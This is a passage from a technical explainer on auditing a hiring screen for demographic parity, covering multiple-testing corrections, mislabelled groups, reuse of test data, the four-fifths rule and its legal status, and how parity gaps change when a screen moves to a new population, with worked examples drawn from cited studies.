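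Their measure multiplies a subgroup's disparity by its share of the population. In the table, women in group B have a selection rate 27 points below everyone else's, but they make up a twelfth of the applicants, so the weighted figure is 2.3 points. Ferrara and colleagues object that this can leave small groups unprotected, and that someone still has to choose a threshold. The weighting has a statistical reason, since no test of realistic size can establish parity for every small subgroup. But it makes a severe, well-measured disparity look minor, so an auditor should also report the unweighted gap and its interval.

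Testing many groups also produces false alarms. The COMPAS data, as Ferrara and colleagues use it, has six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes. These combine into 36 groups, or 83 if the auditor also tests broader ones such as women under 25. If every true gap were zero, testing all 83 at the usual 5% level would produce about four false alarms on average.

Tang and colleagues limit false alarms with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the p-values of m groups from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 5% × k/m, and flags the first k groups. On average, at most 5% of the flagged groups are false alarms. Their proof requires groups that do not overlap, so it covers the 36 full combinations but not a list that contains both women and women under 25. On COMPAS, their method flagged a higher rate of positive predictions for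 African-American men under 25.

To claim that every group's gap is below five points, an employer needs a separate upper bound below five points for each group, but it doesn't need this correction. If some group's gap is actually five points or more, the employer can make the claim only if that group passes by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Getting a bound that low would take about 220 people from a group, even if the group's measured gap were zero and the employer knew the comparison rate exactly. For 36 groups of equal size, that is nearly 8,000 people.

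### Missing and guessed group labels

All these calculations assume that the employer knows who belongs to which group. Suppose another 120 people took the test but declined to state their group, and the screen selected 30 of them. If those 30 all belonged to group A and the 90 who were not selected all belonged to group B, the measured gap would be 8.7 points. If it were the other way round, the gap would be 3.4 points in group B's favour. Fewer than 5% of the group labels are missing, yet this range is wider than the 95% interval, and testing more people won't narrow it if the same share decline to answer.

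The employer could guess the missing labels from names and postcodes, but errors in the guesses distort the gap. Suppose it guesses everyone's group, and 30% of the people it puts in group B really belong to A, while 6% of those it puts in A belong to B. If the errors are unrelated to the screen's decisions, each apparent group is a mixture of the two real ones, and the measured gap is

true gap × (1 − 0.30 − 0.06).

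A true gap of 7.5 points would appear as 4.8 and seem to meet the five-point limit.

Guessed group labels can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the employer assigns people to group B if they live in certain postcodes, and the screen selects 20% of applicants from those postcodes and 30% from elsewhere, whatever their group. The measured gap is ten points, but the true gap between groups is only 6.4 points, because the employer has compared postcodes rather than groups. The employer could check by asking a random subsample of applicants for their group, then seeing how often the guesses are wrong and whether the errors are related to selection.

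### One test set for many models

Test data stays independent of the screen only while nobody uses the results to change the screen. Suppose the employer tests 20 versions that all have a true gap of eight points, and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap. If the versions' sampling errors are independent, the version it keeps will have a measured gap of about 3.5 points on average. Real versions of a screen tend to select many of the same people, so their errors are related and the bias is smaller, but the bias still makes the chosen version look better than it is.

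If the employer fixes all 20 versions before testing any of them, it can allow for the selection by setting the upper bound 2.8 standard errors above the measured gap instead of 1.645, a margin of 6.7 points instead of 4.0. But developers usually look at one result before designing the next version. Even if they learn only whether each version passes or fails, 20 tests could lead them to any of about a million versions. Allowing for all of those would require a margin of about 13 points.

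The simplest remedy is to choose the screen on one set of records and test the final choice once on another. When fresh records are scarce, a developer can use the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and five co-authors introduced in 2015. The developer submits one version of the model at a time to a program that holds the test data. The program measures the gap on both the training and the test data. If the two gaps differ by less than a threshold with noise added, it reports the training gap. Otherwise, it reports the test gap with noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the developer needs new test data.

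The program's use of the test data satisfies differential privacy, which here serves to keep the test results valid. Differential privacy ensures that if one test applicant were replaced with a new person from the same group, the developer would still arrive at any given version of the screen with nearly the same probability. The chosen version must therefore treat test applicants much as it treats people whose records had no influence on the choice. On average, the group's selection rate in the test data is between e^(−ε) and e^ε times its rate in the population. If all the program's answers together satisfy ε = 0.05, a selection rate of 28% will be off by no more than about 1.4 points on average because the test data were reused.

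Dwork and her co-authors demonstrated the reusable holdout on artificial data in which no feature was related to the outcome, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When they selected features by repeatedly consulting an ordinary test set, the resulting classifier appeared to be more than 60% accurate on that set. When they used the reusable holdout instead, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

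The method needs a large test set. One person can change the selection rate among the employer's 400 group B test applicants by 0.25 percentage points. Hiding that change at ε = 0.1 for a single answer requires noise with an average size of 2.5 percentage points, about as large as the sampling error. The privacy accounting also has to include the training gaps that the program reports, since they come from the records of the 20,000 past applicants.

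### The four-fifths rule

The 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Their official text, EEOC (2024), treats a ratio of selection rates below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a group. The screen passes, with a ratio of 25.5/28.5, or 89%. It would have failed if it had selected 91 people from group B instead of 102.

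Comparing selection rates by their ratio can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing them by their difference. Rates of 5% and 3.5% fail the four-fifths rule although they differ by only 1.5 percentage points, while rates of 90% and 75% pass it although they differ by 15. Ferrara and colleagues mistakenly describe the rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between rates. That limit would allow the employer to select 28.5% of group A and only 8.5% of group B, a ratio of about 30%.

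The ratio has sampling error too. The measured ratio passes the screen, but its 95% interval runs from 75% to 107%, so the test doesn't establish that the true ratio is above 80%. Under the EEOC text, a shortfall of more than a fifth may not count as adverse impact if it involves small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, regulators may consider results over a longer period or from similar use elsewhere.

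A screen that clearly fails demographic parity may still be lawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, lets an employer defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A challenger can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

The Guidelines were close to repeal in late 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9, concludes that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and pressure employers into race-based decisions. It also confirms that they were still in effect then. OPM, the agency that oversees federal hiring, has since removed them from its own regulations.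 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, for review. These steps don't change the statute. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* points out that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, so a private employer still has reason to measure the effects of its screen.

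## Why parity in one population can fail in another

Suppose the three-point gap in the employer's test was only sampling error, and the screen actually selects 28% of each group in the employer's home city. The employer then uses the screen in a second city without retraining it or changing its cut-off score, and a gap of nine percentage points appears among the new applicants.

A larger test in the home city would not have revealed this gap, because it comes from a distribution shift. A distribution shift is any difference between the population that supplied the data and the target population, which here means the people the employer will screen.

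### The same screen in a second city

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens when base rates change within groups. Their analysis starts from a formula for a group's selection rate:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

In the hiring example, the true positive rate is the share of suitable people whom the screen selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people it selects. Suppose these rates are 70% and 10% for both groups in both cities. In the home city, 30% of each group would do the job well. In the second city, this base rate is still 30% for group A but only 15% for group B. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants from each group.

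| | Suitable people selected | Unsuitable people selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, either city | 210 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 28% |
| Group B, home city | 210 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 28% |
| Group B, second city | 105 of 150 | 85 of 850 | 19% |

The ratio of the two selection rates in the second city is 68%, so the screen would also fail the four-fifths rule there. It still satisfies equalized odds, because a suitable person has a 70% chance of selection and an unsuitable person a 10% chance, whichever group they belong to. Asiaee and Aryan prove that equalized odds still holds after any shift of this kind.

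Each one-percentage-point drop in the base rate lowers the selection rate by 0.6 points, because it replaces people who have a 70% chance of selection with people who have a 10% chance. If the tolerance is five points, group B's base rate could fall to about 22% before the gap exceeded the tolerance.

A more accurate screen would have a larger parity gap in the second city. The gap would be 15 points for a screen that made no mistakes and zero for one that selected people at random. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, describe this as a direct trade-off between a model's accuracy and any guarantee that its parity will carry over.

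The shift also lowers the share of people selected from group B who are suitable, from 75% in the home city (210 of 280) to 55% in the second city (105 of 190). A recruiter there might conclude that the screen is too generous to group B, even though it selects fewer people from that group.

### When parity survives a change in base rates

When a group's base rate changes, its selection rate changes by that amount multiplied by the difference between its true and false positive rates. If the two selection rates were equal before the move, they will be equal afterwards only if both change by the same amount:

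change in A's base rate × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = change in B's base rate × (TPR_B − FPR_B).

Asiaee and Aryan call this a "shift-robust impossibility" result, since a useful model will rarely meet the condition by chance. The employer's screen has the same error rates for both groups, so both base rates would have to change by the same number of points to preserve parity. If both fell to 15%, for example, both selection rates would fall to 19%. If the difference between the true and false positive rates were 60 points in group A but 40 in group B, a 10-point fall in A's base rate would require a 15-point fall in B's.

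The condition also holds if the screen selects suitable and unsuitable people at the same rate. The theorem lists only the case where this is true of every group, but it has to be true only of the group whose base rate changes. The screen in an earlier example, which selected carefully in group A and took 30% of group B at random, would keep perfect parity in the second city because its decisions about group B don't depend on suitability.

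Parity does not always survive when both base rates change in the same proportion, although Asiaee and Aryan suggest in a separate remark that it does. Suppose the base rates are 40% and 20%, and the difference between the true and false positive rates is 60 points in both groups. If both base rates halve, one selection rate falls by 12 points and the other by six, so selection rates that were equal before no longer are.

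The theorem concerns exact parity, but an employer usually tolerates some gap, and a small change in base rates produces only a small one. Chen and colleagues give an upper bound that a developer can calculate in advance. The new gap is at most the old gap plus, for each of the two groups, the largest expected change in its base rate multiplied by the difference between its true and false positive rates. If the employer is confident that neither group's base rate will differ from its rate in the home city by more than five points, the new gap is at most six points. It would reach six only if the base rates moved in opposite directions. If they move together, the gap can be much smaller than the bound.

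A shift can also reduce a gap. If the employer had started in the second city and moved to the first, a nine-point gap would have disappeared.

### Whether suitable people look the same everywhere

These results assume that, within each group, applications from suitable people look the same in both cities, as do those from unsuitable people. Formally, the distribution of features given the outcome and the group stays fixed. This assumption is most plausible when the outcome causes the features. For example, a disease may become more common in one group without its symptoms changing. Asiaee and Aryan introduce the problem with a hospital facing this kind of change.

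Hiring fits the assumption less well, because an application also depends on local schools, employers and customs. Suppose group B's base rate stays at 30% in the second city, but most of its suitable applicants trained at a college that rarely appeared in the screen's training data. If the true positive rate for group B falls from 70% to 50%, its selection rate falls to 22%. That creates a six-point gap between the groups' selection rates, and the screen no longer satisfies equalized odds either. The selection-rate formula still holds, but the employer can no longer use the home city's error rates in it.

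Asiaee and Aryan tested their theory on artificial data, varying the two groups' base rates between 10% and 70%. The parity gap grew from nearly zero to more than 20 points as the base rates diverged, while a measure of the difference in error rates stayed at about three points. Because they generated the data to satisfy their theory's assumption, the test confirms the algebra but does not show how often real populations behave this way.

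They also resampled the Adult census data to give women and men chosen base rates. With base rates of 20% and 25%, an uncorrected model had a parity gap of 14.9 points. With 8% and 45%, the gap was 21.6 points, which is 6.7 points higher. For a single model with the accuracy they report, the formula gives a rise of at least ten points. These figures therefore support the direction of the effect but not its size.

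### Features, outcomes and group shares

Base rates are only one of the things that can differ between two cities.

| What differs in the second city | Parity gap between A and B | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate within a group, while suitable and unsuitable people look the same as before | Usually changes | Still holds |
| How common certain features are within a group, such as gaps between jobs | Can change | Can fail |
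| Which features make someone suitable, for example because the job is different | Stays the same | Can fail |
| The share of applicants who belong to each group | Stays the same | Still holds |

The parity gap does not use true outcomes, so it can change only if the features of people within a group change. A lower base rate affects the gap because it usually means that more applicants have features the screen rejects. If group B's recorded base rate were lower only because local supervisors marked people down, the screen would still select 28% of the group.

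For changes in how common features are, Chen and colleagues give another upper bound. Let β be a group's selection rate in the home city. For each kind of applicant in the group, let ω be the number of times as common that kind is in the second city. The group can add at most

√(β(1 − β) · Var(ω))

to the parity gap, where Var(ω) is the variance of ω across the group's home applicants. Suppose half of group B's applicants are of kinds that become 20% more common in the second city, and the other half are of kinds that become 20% less common. The variance is 0.04, so with a selection rate of 28%, the bound is nine points. The actual change can't exceed 5.6 points, which would happen if everyone the screen selects belonged to the kinds that became less common.

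The hiring screen can itself cause such a shift. Chen and colleagues point out that people who want loans may change their features, or stop applying, in response to a lender's model. Similarly, if applicants in group A can more easily afford coaching on how to pass the hiring screen, a gap in pass rates can open even if the employer stays in the same place.

A change in group shares has a simpler effect. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, write the overall selection rate as

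A's rate + B's share × (B's rate − A's rate).

If the screen selects 28% of group A and 19% of group B, it selects 26.5% of all applicants when a sixth are in group B, and 23.5% when half are. The gap between the groups is nine points either way, because each group's selection rate is calculated only within that group. Taturyan and colleagues show that a model satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall selection rate is the same for every mix of the two groups.

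The gap between other groups may still change. The screen in an earlier example selected 35% of women and 25% of men in group A, but 5% of women and 55% of men in group B. With a sixth of each sex in group B, it selected 30% of both women and men overall. If group B grew to half of each sex, groups A and B would still have equal selection rates, but the screen would select 20% of women and 40% of men.

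### Census data across states and years

Real populations usually differ in several of these ways at once. The best-known tests use the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) turned its data into prediction tasks to replace the ageing Adult dataset. One task is to predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year, with earning above that amount as the favourable outcome.

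A model trained on the whole country had a selection rate 17.7 percentage points higher for White people than for Black people. Setting a separate cut-off for each group reduced the gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 79.2%. Ding and colleagues then trained models on single states, set the cut-offs to achieve parity there, and tested each model on the other 49 states. A model that achieved parity in its own state often had a gap elsewhere. Accuracy and parity could each get better or worse, with no obvious pattern. The researchers repeated the experiment with four other outcomes, including employment and public health insurance.

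Even within one country, the result depends on where the developer enforces parity. When Ding and colleagues enforced it separately in each state and combined the results, the national gap was 0.6 points in favour of Black people. Parity in every state does not guarantee national parity, because the two groups are spread differently across states with different selection rates. For the same reason, individual states can have much larger gaps when the national gap is 0.3 points.

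US states differ widely in income and racial makeup. In the 2019 data that Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) used for *Context matters for fairness*, about 51% of workers in Maryland earned more than $50,000, compared with 28% in Arkansas. Black people made up 30% of the sample in Mississippi but 0.4% in Montana, where only 20 Black people remained after data cleaning. Ghodsi and colleagues trained a model on each state and measured the differences in its error rates between racial groups in every other state. These differences varied by state and were generally larger than those for a model trained on the whole country. Equalized odds therefore did not transfer as reliably as the theorem might suggest, probably because people with the same outcome have different features in different states.

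A small difference in error rates between groups can mean that a model does badly on all of them. The model trained on data from Puerto Rico, where only 12% earned more than $50,000, did well on one measure because it wrongly rejected most high earners in both the minority groups and the majority.

Ding and colleagues found that parity was more stable over time than between states, but they left open why. They trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap stayed essentially constant, both for an ordinary model and for three kinds of model with fairness corrections.

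Chen and colleagues provide a possible answer. They used a statistical test to measure how much each variable had shifted. Between states, several features shifted far more than income did, with race shifting most. Within states over time, income shifted more than any of the features. Pay rose between 2014 and 2018 while the threshold stayed at $50,000, so more people passed it without changing their occupation or working hours. A model given the same features makes the same selections, so its accuracy falls while its parity gap stays the same.

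But the parity gap between women and men grew in some states when Chen and colleagues applied models trained on each state's 2014 data to data from 2018. Ding and colleagues had compared White and Black people across the whole country, and opposite changes in different states can cancel out in a national figure.

Chen and colleagues also compared their bounds with the actual changes. For shifts over time, the base-rate bound was too high but of the right order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the feature bound for demographic parity was useful only for some cut-off scores. Each bound assumes a single kind of shift, and Chen and colleagues note that a developer cannot simply add the two bounds when both kinds occur.

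### Tests since 2025

Recent studies confirm that fairness measures can change between places and over time, but most of them measure error rates rather than selection rates.

Taturyan and colleagues trained income models on Californian census data and tested them on 11 other states. With two standard methods of enforcing parity, the overall selection rate was lower in states with a larger share of White residents, which they call a systematic geographic bias. Their own method, which aims for a fixed overall selection rate as well as a small gap between groups, stayed closest to its target in every state. But when groups are selected at nearly the same rate, a change in their shares of the population hardly affects the overall rate, so much of the variation between states probably came from other differences. Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that real differences between states do not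 exactly match their model, in which only the group shares change.

Some fairness improvements do carry over to other populations. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models on Californian data to predict who had public health insurance, then tested them on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California. A new method gave women and men the most similar true positive rates in every state. Three older fairness methods stayed close to an ordinary model in every state, so they had little improvement to lose outside California. These results are for equal true positive rates, which should in theory transfer more easily than demographic parity.

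Hospital records provide a harder test of that theory. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records of about 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. At the start, the models' false positive rates were 9 to 12 percentage points lower for women than for men, and the gap grew in all three models. If only base rates had changed, the false positive rates would have stayed the same, so the features of patients with the same outcome must have changed too.

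Davis and colleagues do not report the share of each group that the models flagged as high-risk. For the model that predicts death, however, about 99% of patients survived, so the share of a group that it flagged was almost the same as the group's false positive rate. The gap between women and men in the share flagged therefore almost certainly grew along with the gap in their false positive rates.

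The pattern was different for race. The pneumonia model's false positive rate rose more for Black patients than for White patients, while the readmission model's racial gaps stayed stable although its overall accuracy declined. A fall in accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign that a gap between groups has changed.

Training on data from many places may not avoid these problems. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) tested this with intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals, by training a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital and then adding 1,000 from another. At one hospital, data from any of the others made the model more accurate overall and for White and Black patients, but usually less accurate for patients of other races. Choosing hospitals with similar patients, or with more patients from the group in question, did not reliably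 help.

Tan and colleagues identify a mismatch in outcome rates as a major obstacle. Models were less accurate for groups whose share of positive predictions was far from their share of positive outcomes. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If a model predicts a positive outcome for 40% of a group and only 25% have one, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. The study measured accuracy for each group, not parity, so it shows only that pooling data can help one group and harm another.

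A move to a new population can change the parity gap, but the employer's 20,000 past applicants keep the same privacy guarantee.

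## How to check a parity target on a new population

The employer discovered the nine-point gap in the second city only after it started using the screen there. It could have measured the gap beforehand by running the screen on local applications without acting on the results.

### A check before deployment

1. Name the target population and the largest acceptable gap before looking at any results. The employer chooses everyone who will apply to its second-city office over the next year, and a limit of five percentage points in either direction.
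2. Freeze the screen, including its cut-off score, and run it on a random sample of applications from that population. Recruiters read every application as usual and don't see the screen's answers.
3. Calculate each group's selection rate and the gap, with an interval for each.
4. Deploy the screen if the whole interval for the gap is within the limit, adjust the screen if the whole interval is outside it, and otherwise collect more data.
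5. Repeat the check after deployment.

The employer plans to collect applications from 1,700 people in each group and check the results twice, after 600 from each group and again at the end. Checking twice raises the risk of a wrong conclusion, so each interval extends 1.96 standard errors instead of 1.645. This limits the risk of wrongly clearing the screen, or of wrongly finding a violation, to at most about 5%.

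| People tested per group | Selected from A | Selected from B | Gap | Interval for the gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 165 (27.5%) | 123 (20.5%) | 7.0 points | 2.2 to 11.8 | Collect more data |
| 1,700 | 476 (28%) | 323 (19%) | 9.0 points | 6.2 to 11.8 | Adjust the screen |

The separate intervals show which group's rate has changed. Group A's interval runs from 25.9% to 30.1%, which includes its home-city rate of 28%. Group B's interval runs from 17.1% to 20.9%, so its rate has clearly fallen.

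With 1,700 people from each group, the employer has about an 80% chance of clearing the screen if the true gap is zero, and about the same chance of establishing a violation if the gap is nine points. If the true gap is three or seven points, the final look is conclusive only about a quarter of the time. Many offices will never receive 1,700 applications from a small group in a year. They can't test a five-point limit this precisely, and may have to keep recruiters reading every application while they collect more data.

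Outside auditors often have a limited number of queries and would rather stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) designed a test for them in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. After every answer from the model, the auditor finds the pair of selection rates outside the limit that best fits the results so far, and the best-fitting pair within the limit. The auditor then takes the logarithm of the first pair's likelihood divided by the second's. The model fails if this value reaches 2.77 and passes if it drops to −1.56. If neither happens before the queries run out, the test ends with no decision.

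With a five-point limit, the test found the violation in 15 of 20 runs on a model that predicts Californians' incomes and had a 9.2-point gap between women and men. It used 2,349 people on average, and the other five runs were still undecided after 4,000. For a model with a 17.2-point gap on the Adult census data, the test needed only 191 people on average.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping thresholds do not have exact error rates. A system passes once its measured gap is about 1.8 standard errors inside the limit, and an auditor who checks the gap after every answer has thousands of chances to reach that threshold by luck. The employer's plan is less flexible, but its error rates are known.

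### No need to wait for outcomes

The employer can finish this check before the screen rejects anyone, because the only data required are the applicants' features and group membership. To check equalized odds, the employer would also need to know which applicants were suitable, and it might have to employ people for a year to find out.

Even if every outcome were known, the check on error rates would be less precise than the parity check. Only 15% of the 1,700 people from group B, or 255, are suitable, so the standard error is about 3.5 points for the gap in true positive rates, compared with 1.4 for the parity gap. Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested two Adult models whose true positive rates differed between the sexes by 7.5 and 8.2 points. After using every high earner in the test data, 16 of 20 runs were undecided for the first model and 14 of 20 for the second. Those gaps were also harder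 to detect because they were closer to the five-point limit than the parity gaps in their other tests.

### Missing groups and skewed samples

If some applicants don't state their group, the employer should report the range of gaps that their answers could produce, as in the home-city test. Guessing groups from names and postcodes is riskier in a new place, because the guesses can become less accurate. Suppose a rule correctly assigns 80% of group B to group B but also assigns 5% of group A to it. If half the applicants belong to group B, about 6% of those assigned to B are actually from A. If only a sixth of applicants belong to B, that share rises to about 24%. The employer therefore has to check the guesses again on local applicants.

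The sample may be skewed. Suppose the employer collects many of its group B applications at careers fairs, so 60% of its group B sample are recent graduates, compared with 30% of all group B applicants in the city. The screen selects 33% of the graduates and 13% of the others. The selection rate in the sample is then 25%, and the gap appears to be an acceptable three points.

The employer can correct this by weighting graduates and non-graduates by their share of the target population divided by their share of the sample. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.5 and each non-graduate 1.75. The weighted selection rate is 19%, and the nine-point gap reappears. The estimate is noisier because each non-graduate now counts 3.5 times as much as a graduate.

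In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) build such weights into a test that remains valid when the sampling method differs between groups or changes over time. In an experiment with health insurance data, they deliberately sampled some regions more than others. The test took longer to find a violation than with a uniform sample, but false alarms stayed within the intended rate.

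Weighting works only if the employer knows how common each kind of applicant is in the target population, for example from its log of all applications. The screen also has to pass graduates who attend careers fairs at about the same rate as graduates who don't. If the sample contains no older applicants, weighting can't make up for their absence.

### Adjusting the screen

The simplest adjustment in the second city is to lower group B's cut-off until the screen selects 476 of the group's 1,700 sampled applicants instead of 323. Both groups' selection rates are then 28% in the sample, and sampling error is unlikely to put the true gap above about three points. But a US employer can't legally set different cut-offs for applicants of different races or sexes. It would have to try something else, such as removing a feature that few local applicants from group B have, and then test the changed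 screen on new applicants.

Asiaee and Aryan propose a more elaborate correction that still needs no outcomes from the new city. Like their theory, it assumes that within each group, suitable people look the same in both cities, and so do unsuitable people.

The first step is to estimate each group's local base rate, for example by solving the selection-rate formula for it. Group B's selection rate of 19% is nine points above its false positive rate of 10%. Each percentage point of base rate adds 0.6 points to the selection rate, so group B's base rate must be 15%.

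The next step corrects the model's predicted probabilities. If π is the group's base rate at home and π′ the one in the new city, the correction multiplies an applicant's odds of being suitable by

[π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

For group B this factor is 0.41, so an applicant with a 50% chance of being suitable according to the home-city model has a 29% chance in the second city. Finally, the method tries a range of selection rates, using the same selection rate for every group each time. For each rate, it sets every group's cut-off to produce that rate and estimates the error. It then keeps the rate with the lowest estimated error.

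The error estimate needs no local outcomes either. The share of a group that the screen gets wrong is

base rate × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

With the original cut-off, the screen's error rate for group B is 16% in the home city and 13% in the second city. The screen becomes more accurate for group B while the parity gap opens, so an employer that monitored only accuracy would not notice the gap.

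The probability correction adds little to parity. It never changes the order of applicants within a group, so at a given selection rate the screen selects the same people with or without it. The correction can affect only the common rate that the method sets.

On artificial data, Asiaee and Aryan swapped the two groups' base rates, from 30% and 50% to 50% and 30%. The original model then had a parity gap of 10.6 points. Equalising the selection rates without correcting the probabilities reduced the gap to 2.3 points, and the full method reduced it to 2.0. Results varied by more than a point between runs, so the difference between 2.3 and 2.0 means little. About 500 people per group from the new population were enough to bring the gap below five points.

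The method reduced gaps from 14.9–21.6 points to 0.4–1.3 points on the Adult data with three artificial pairs of base rates. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.0% when the groups' base rates were 20% and 25%, and from 84.6% to 82.1% when they were 15% and 40%.

Restoring parity this way also moves predictions further from equalized odds. On the artificial data, the gaps between the groups in true and false positive rates added up to 2.9 points before the correction and about 15 after it. The employer's screen satisfied equalized odds in the second city before the adjustment but not after it.

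### Estimates without a local sample

An employer that has not yet opened an office in a city may have no local applications to test, but it can still find out how much the gap has varied elsewhere. If it has records from ten regions, it can train a screen and set the cut-off on nine of them, measure the gap in the tenth, and repeat this until each region has been held out once.

If the largest of the ten gaps is seven points, and the new city is no more unusual than the ten regions, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its gap will be larger than seven points. To reduce that chance to 5%, the employer would need 19 regions. The city may well be more unusual if the employer is expanding there for a different kind of workforce. Ding and colleagues found no obvious pattern when they moved income models between US states, so the employer can't safely rely on a region that seems similar either. Holding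 out years instead of regions shows how quickly the gap changes in one place.

The employer can also use the selection-rate formula to calculate the gap under different assumptions about the new city. The table shows group A's selection rate minus group B's, in percentage points, if group A's rate stays at 28% and group B's false positive rate stays at 10%.

| Group B's base rate | True positive rate of 70% | 60% | 50% |
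|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 20% | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 25% | 3 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 35% | −3 | 0.5 | 4 |

With a true positive rate of 70%, the employer only needs to be confident that group B's base rate is above about 22%, as calculated earlier. If the true positive rate might be as low as 50%, even an unchanged base rate of 30% breaks the limit. The employer would then learn more by checking whether the screen works poorly on local qualifications than by refining its estimate of the base rate.

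The plausible range should describe applicants rather than residents. Even in a city where few group B residents have the right training, many group B applicants might be suitable, because untrained people might not apply. The calculation also depends on the home city's true and false positive rates, which the employer can't measure without outcomes. A direct test on local applicants avoids both problems, so the table is best used to decide whether a city looks risky enough to delay the launch.

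### Guarantees for a range of populations

Formal methods can cover a range of populations at once. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced Shifty, which trains models for populations whose demographic make-up may change. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) calculates the largest gap a finished model could have in any population close to the tested one. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far people's features would have to change to turn one population into the other. STABLE, by Taturyan and colleagues, is designed to keep a model's overall selection rate steady when group shares change.

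| Method | Inputs | Output | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifty | Training data, a fairness limit, a confidence level and the possible changes in demographic make-up | A model that meets the limit under all those changes with the chosen confidence, or no model | Features and outcomes within each demographic category |
| Wasserstein certificate | A finished model, a sample and a maximum distance | The largest gap in any population within that distance | The share of people with each combination of group and outcome |
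| STABLE | Training data, a target selection rate and a range of group shares | A mixture of models whose overall selection rate stays near the target | Features and outcomes within each group |

None of these guarantees was designed for the second city, where group B's base rate halved.

Shifty could help with problems like the earlier example, in which a screen's gap between women and men depended on group B's share of the applicants. If that share is q for each sex, men's selection rate minus women's is 60q − 10 percentage points. The gap stays within five points only if q is between 8% and 25%. An employer that expects a share between 10% and 20% could therefore use this screen, apart from sampling error. If the share might reach 50%, the gap could be 20 points, and Shifty would have to find a different model or return none.

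In the simplest version of the Wasserstein certificate, nobody's features may change by more than the maximum distance. Suppose the only feature is a score from 0 to 100, the cut-off is 60 and the maximum distance is two points. In the home city, 4% of group A score within two points below the cut-off, and 3% of group B score within two points above it. In the worst nearby population, all those people cross the cut-off. Group A's selection rate rises from 28% to 32% and group B's falls from 28% to 25%, so the certified maximum gap is seven percentage points.

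Other versions limit the average change instead. In the worst case, the change can then fall mainly on a small group, whose members have little effect on the average. Ehyaei and colleagues note that a limit is much harder to certify when the minority is a small part of the population.

Their method allows features to change but treats any change in a person's group or outcome as infinitely large. The certificate therefore covers only populations with the same base rates as the tested one. This excludes the second city, however large the maximum distance is. A large enough distance might still happen to cover the nine-point gap, because that gap comes from applicants' features. But the employer would need local data to know what distance was large enough, and with a sample of local applications it could measure the gap directly.

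Ehyaei and colleagues tested the certificate on applications for home-equity credit. They trained 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 applications and compared each certified gap with the model's actual gap on the full dataset. The certified gap was usually larger, as it should be. But every sample came from that same dataset, so the experiment tested whether the certificate protects against sampling error, not whether it holds on a new population.

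STABLE combines models trained on reweighted versions of the data, each representing a different mix of groups. It chooses the combination with the lowest estimated error that keeps the overall selection rate close to a target t. For each mix of groups, it takes the squared difference between the overall rate and t, then limits the average, which is

gap² × variance of B's share + (average overall rate − t)².

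The first term depends on the parity gap, and the second on whether the model selects the right number of people overall. Suppose a screen selects 28% of group A and 19% of group B, and the target for the overall rate is 28%. If B's share of the population could be anything from 10% to 90%, the overall rate typically misses the target by about five points, mostly because its average is 23.5%. Controlling the overall rate is useful to a lender with a fixed budget, but demographic parity doesn't require it.

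On Adult and COMPAS, STABLE stayed closer to its target than the competing methods as the group shares changed, but on Adult it lost more accuracy when enforcing parity. Its guarantee applies to a model that selects each person at random, with a probability equal to their score. If the employer instead selected everyone above a cut-off, the guarantee would cover only average scores, and groups with equal average scores can still have very different selection rates.

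### Monitoring after deployment

An employer that repeats an ordinary test every week will eventually get a false alarm. If the true gap is exactly at the limit and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%.

Chugg and colleagues avoid this problem with a test based on betting. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the screen favours group A by more than the limit L. She bets on pairs of new applicants, one from each group. After each pair, she multiplies her money by

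1 + s · (h_A − h_B − L),

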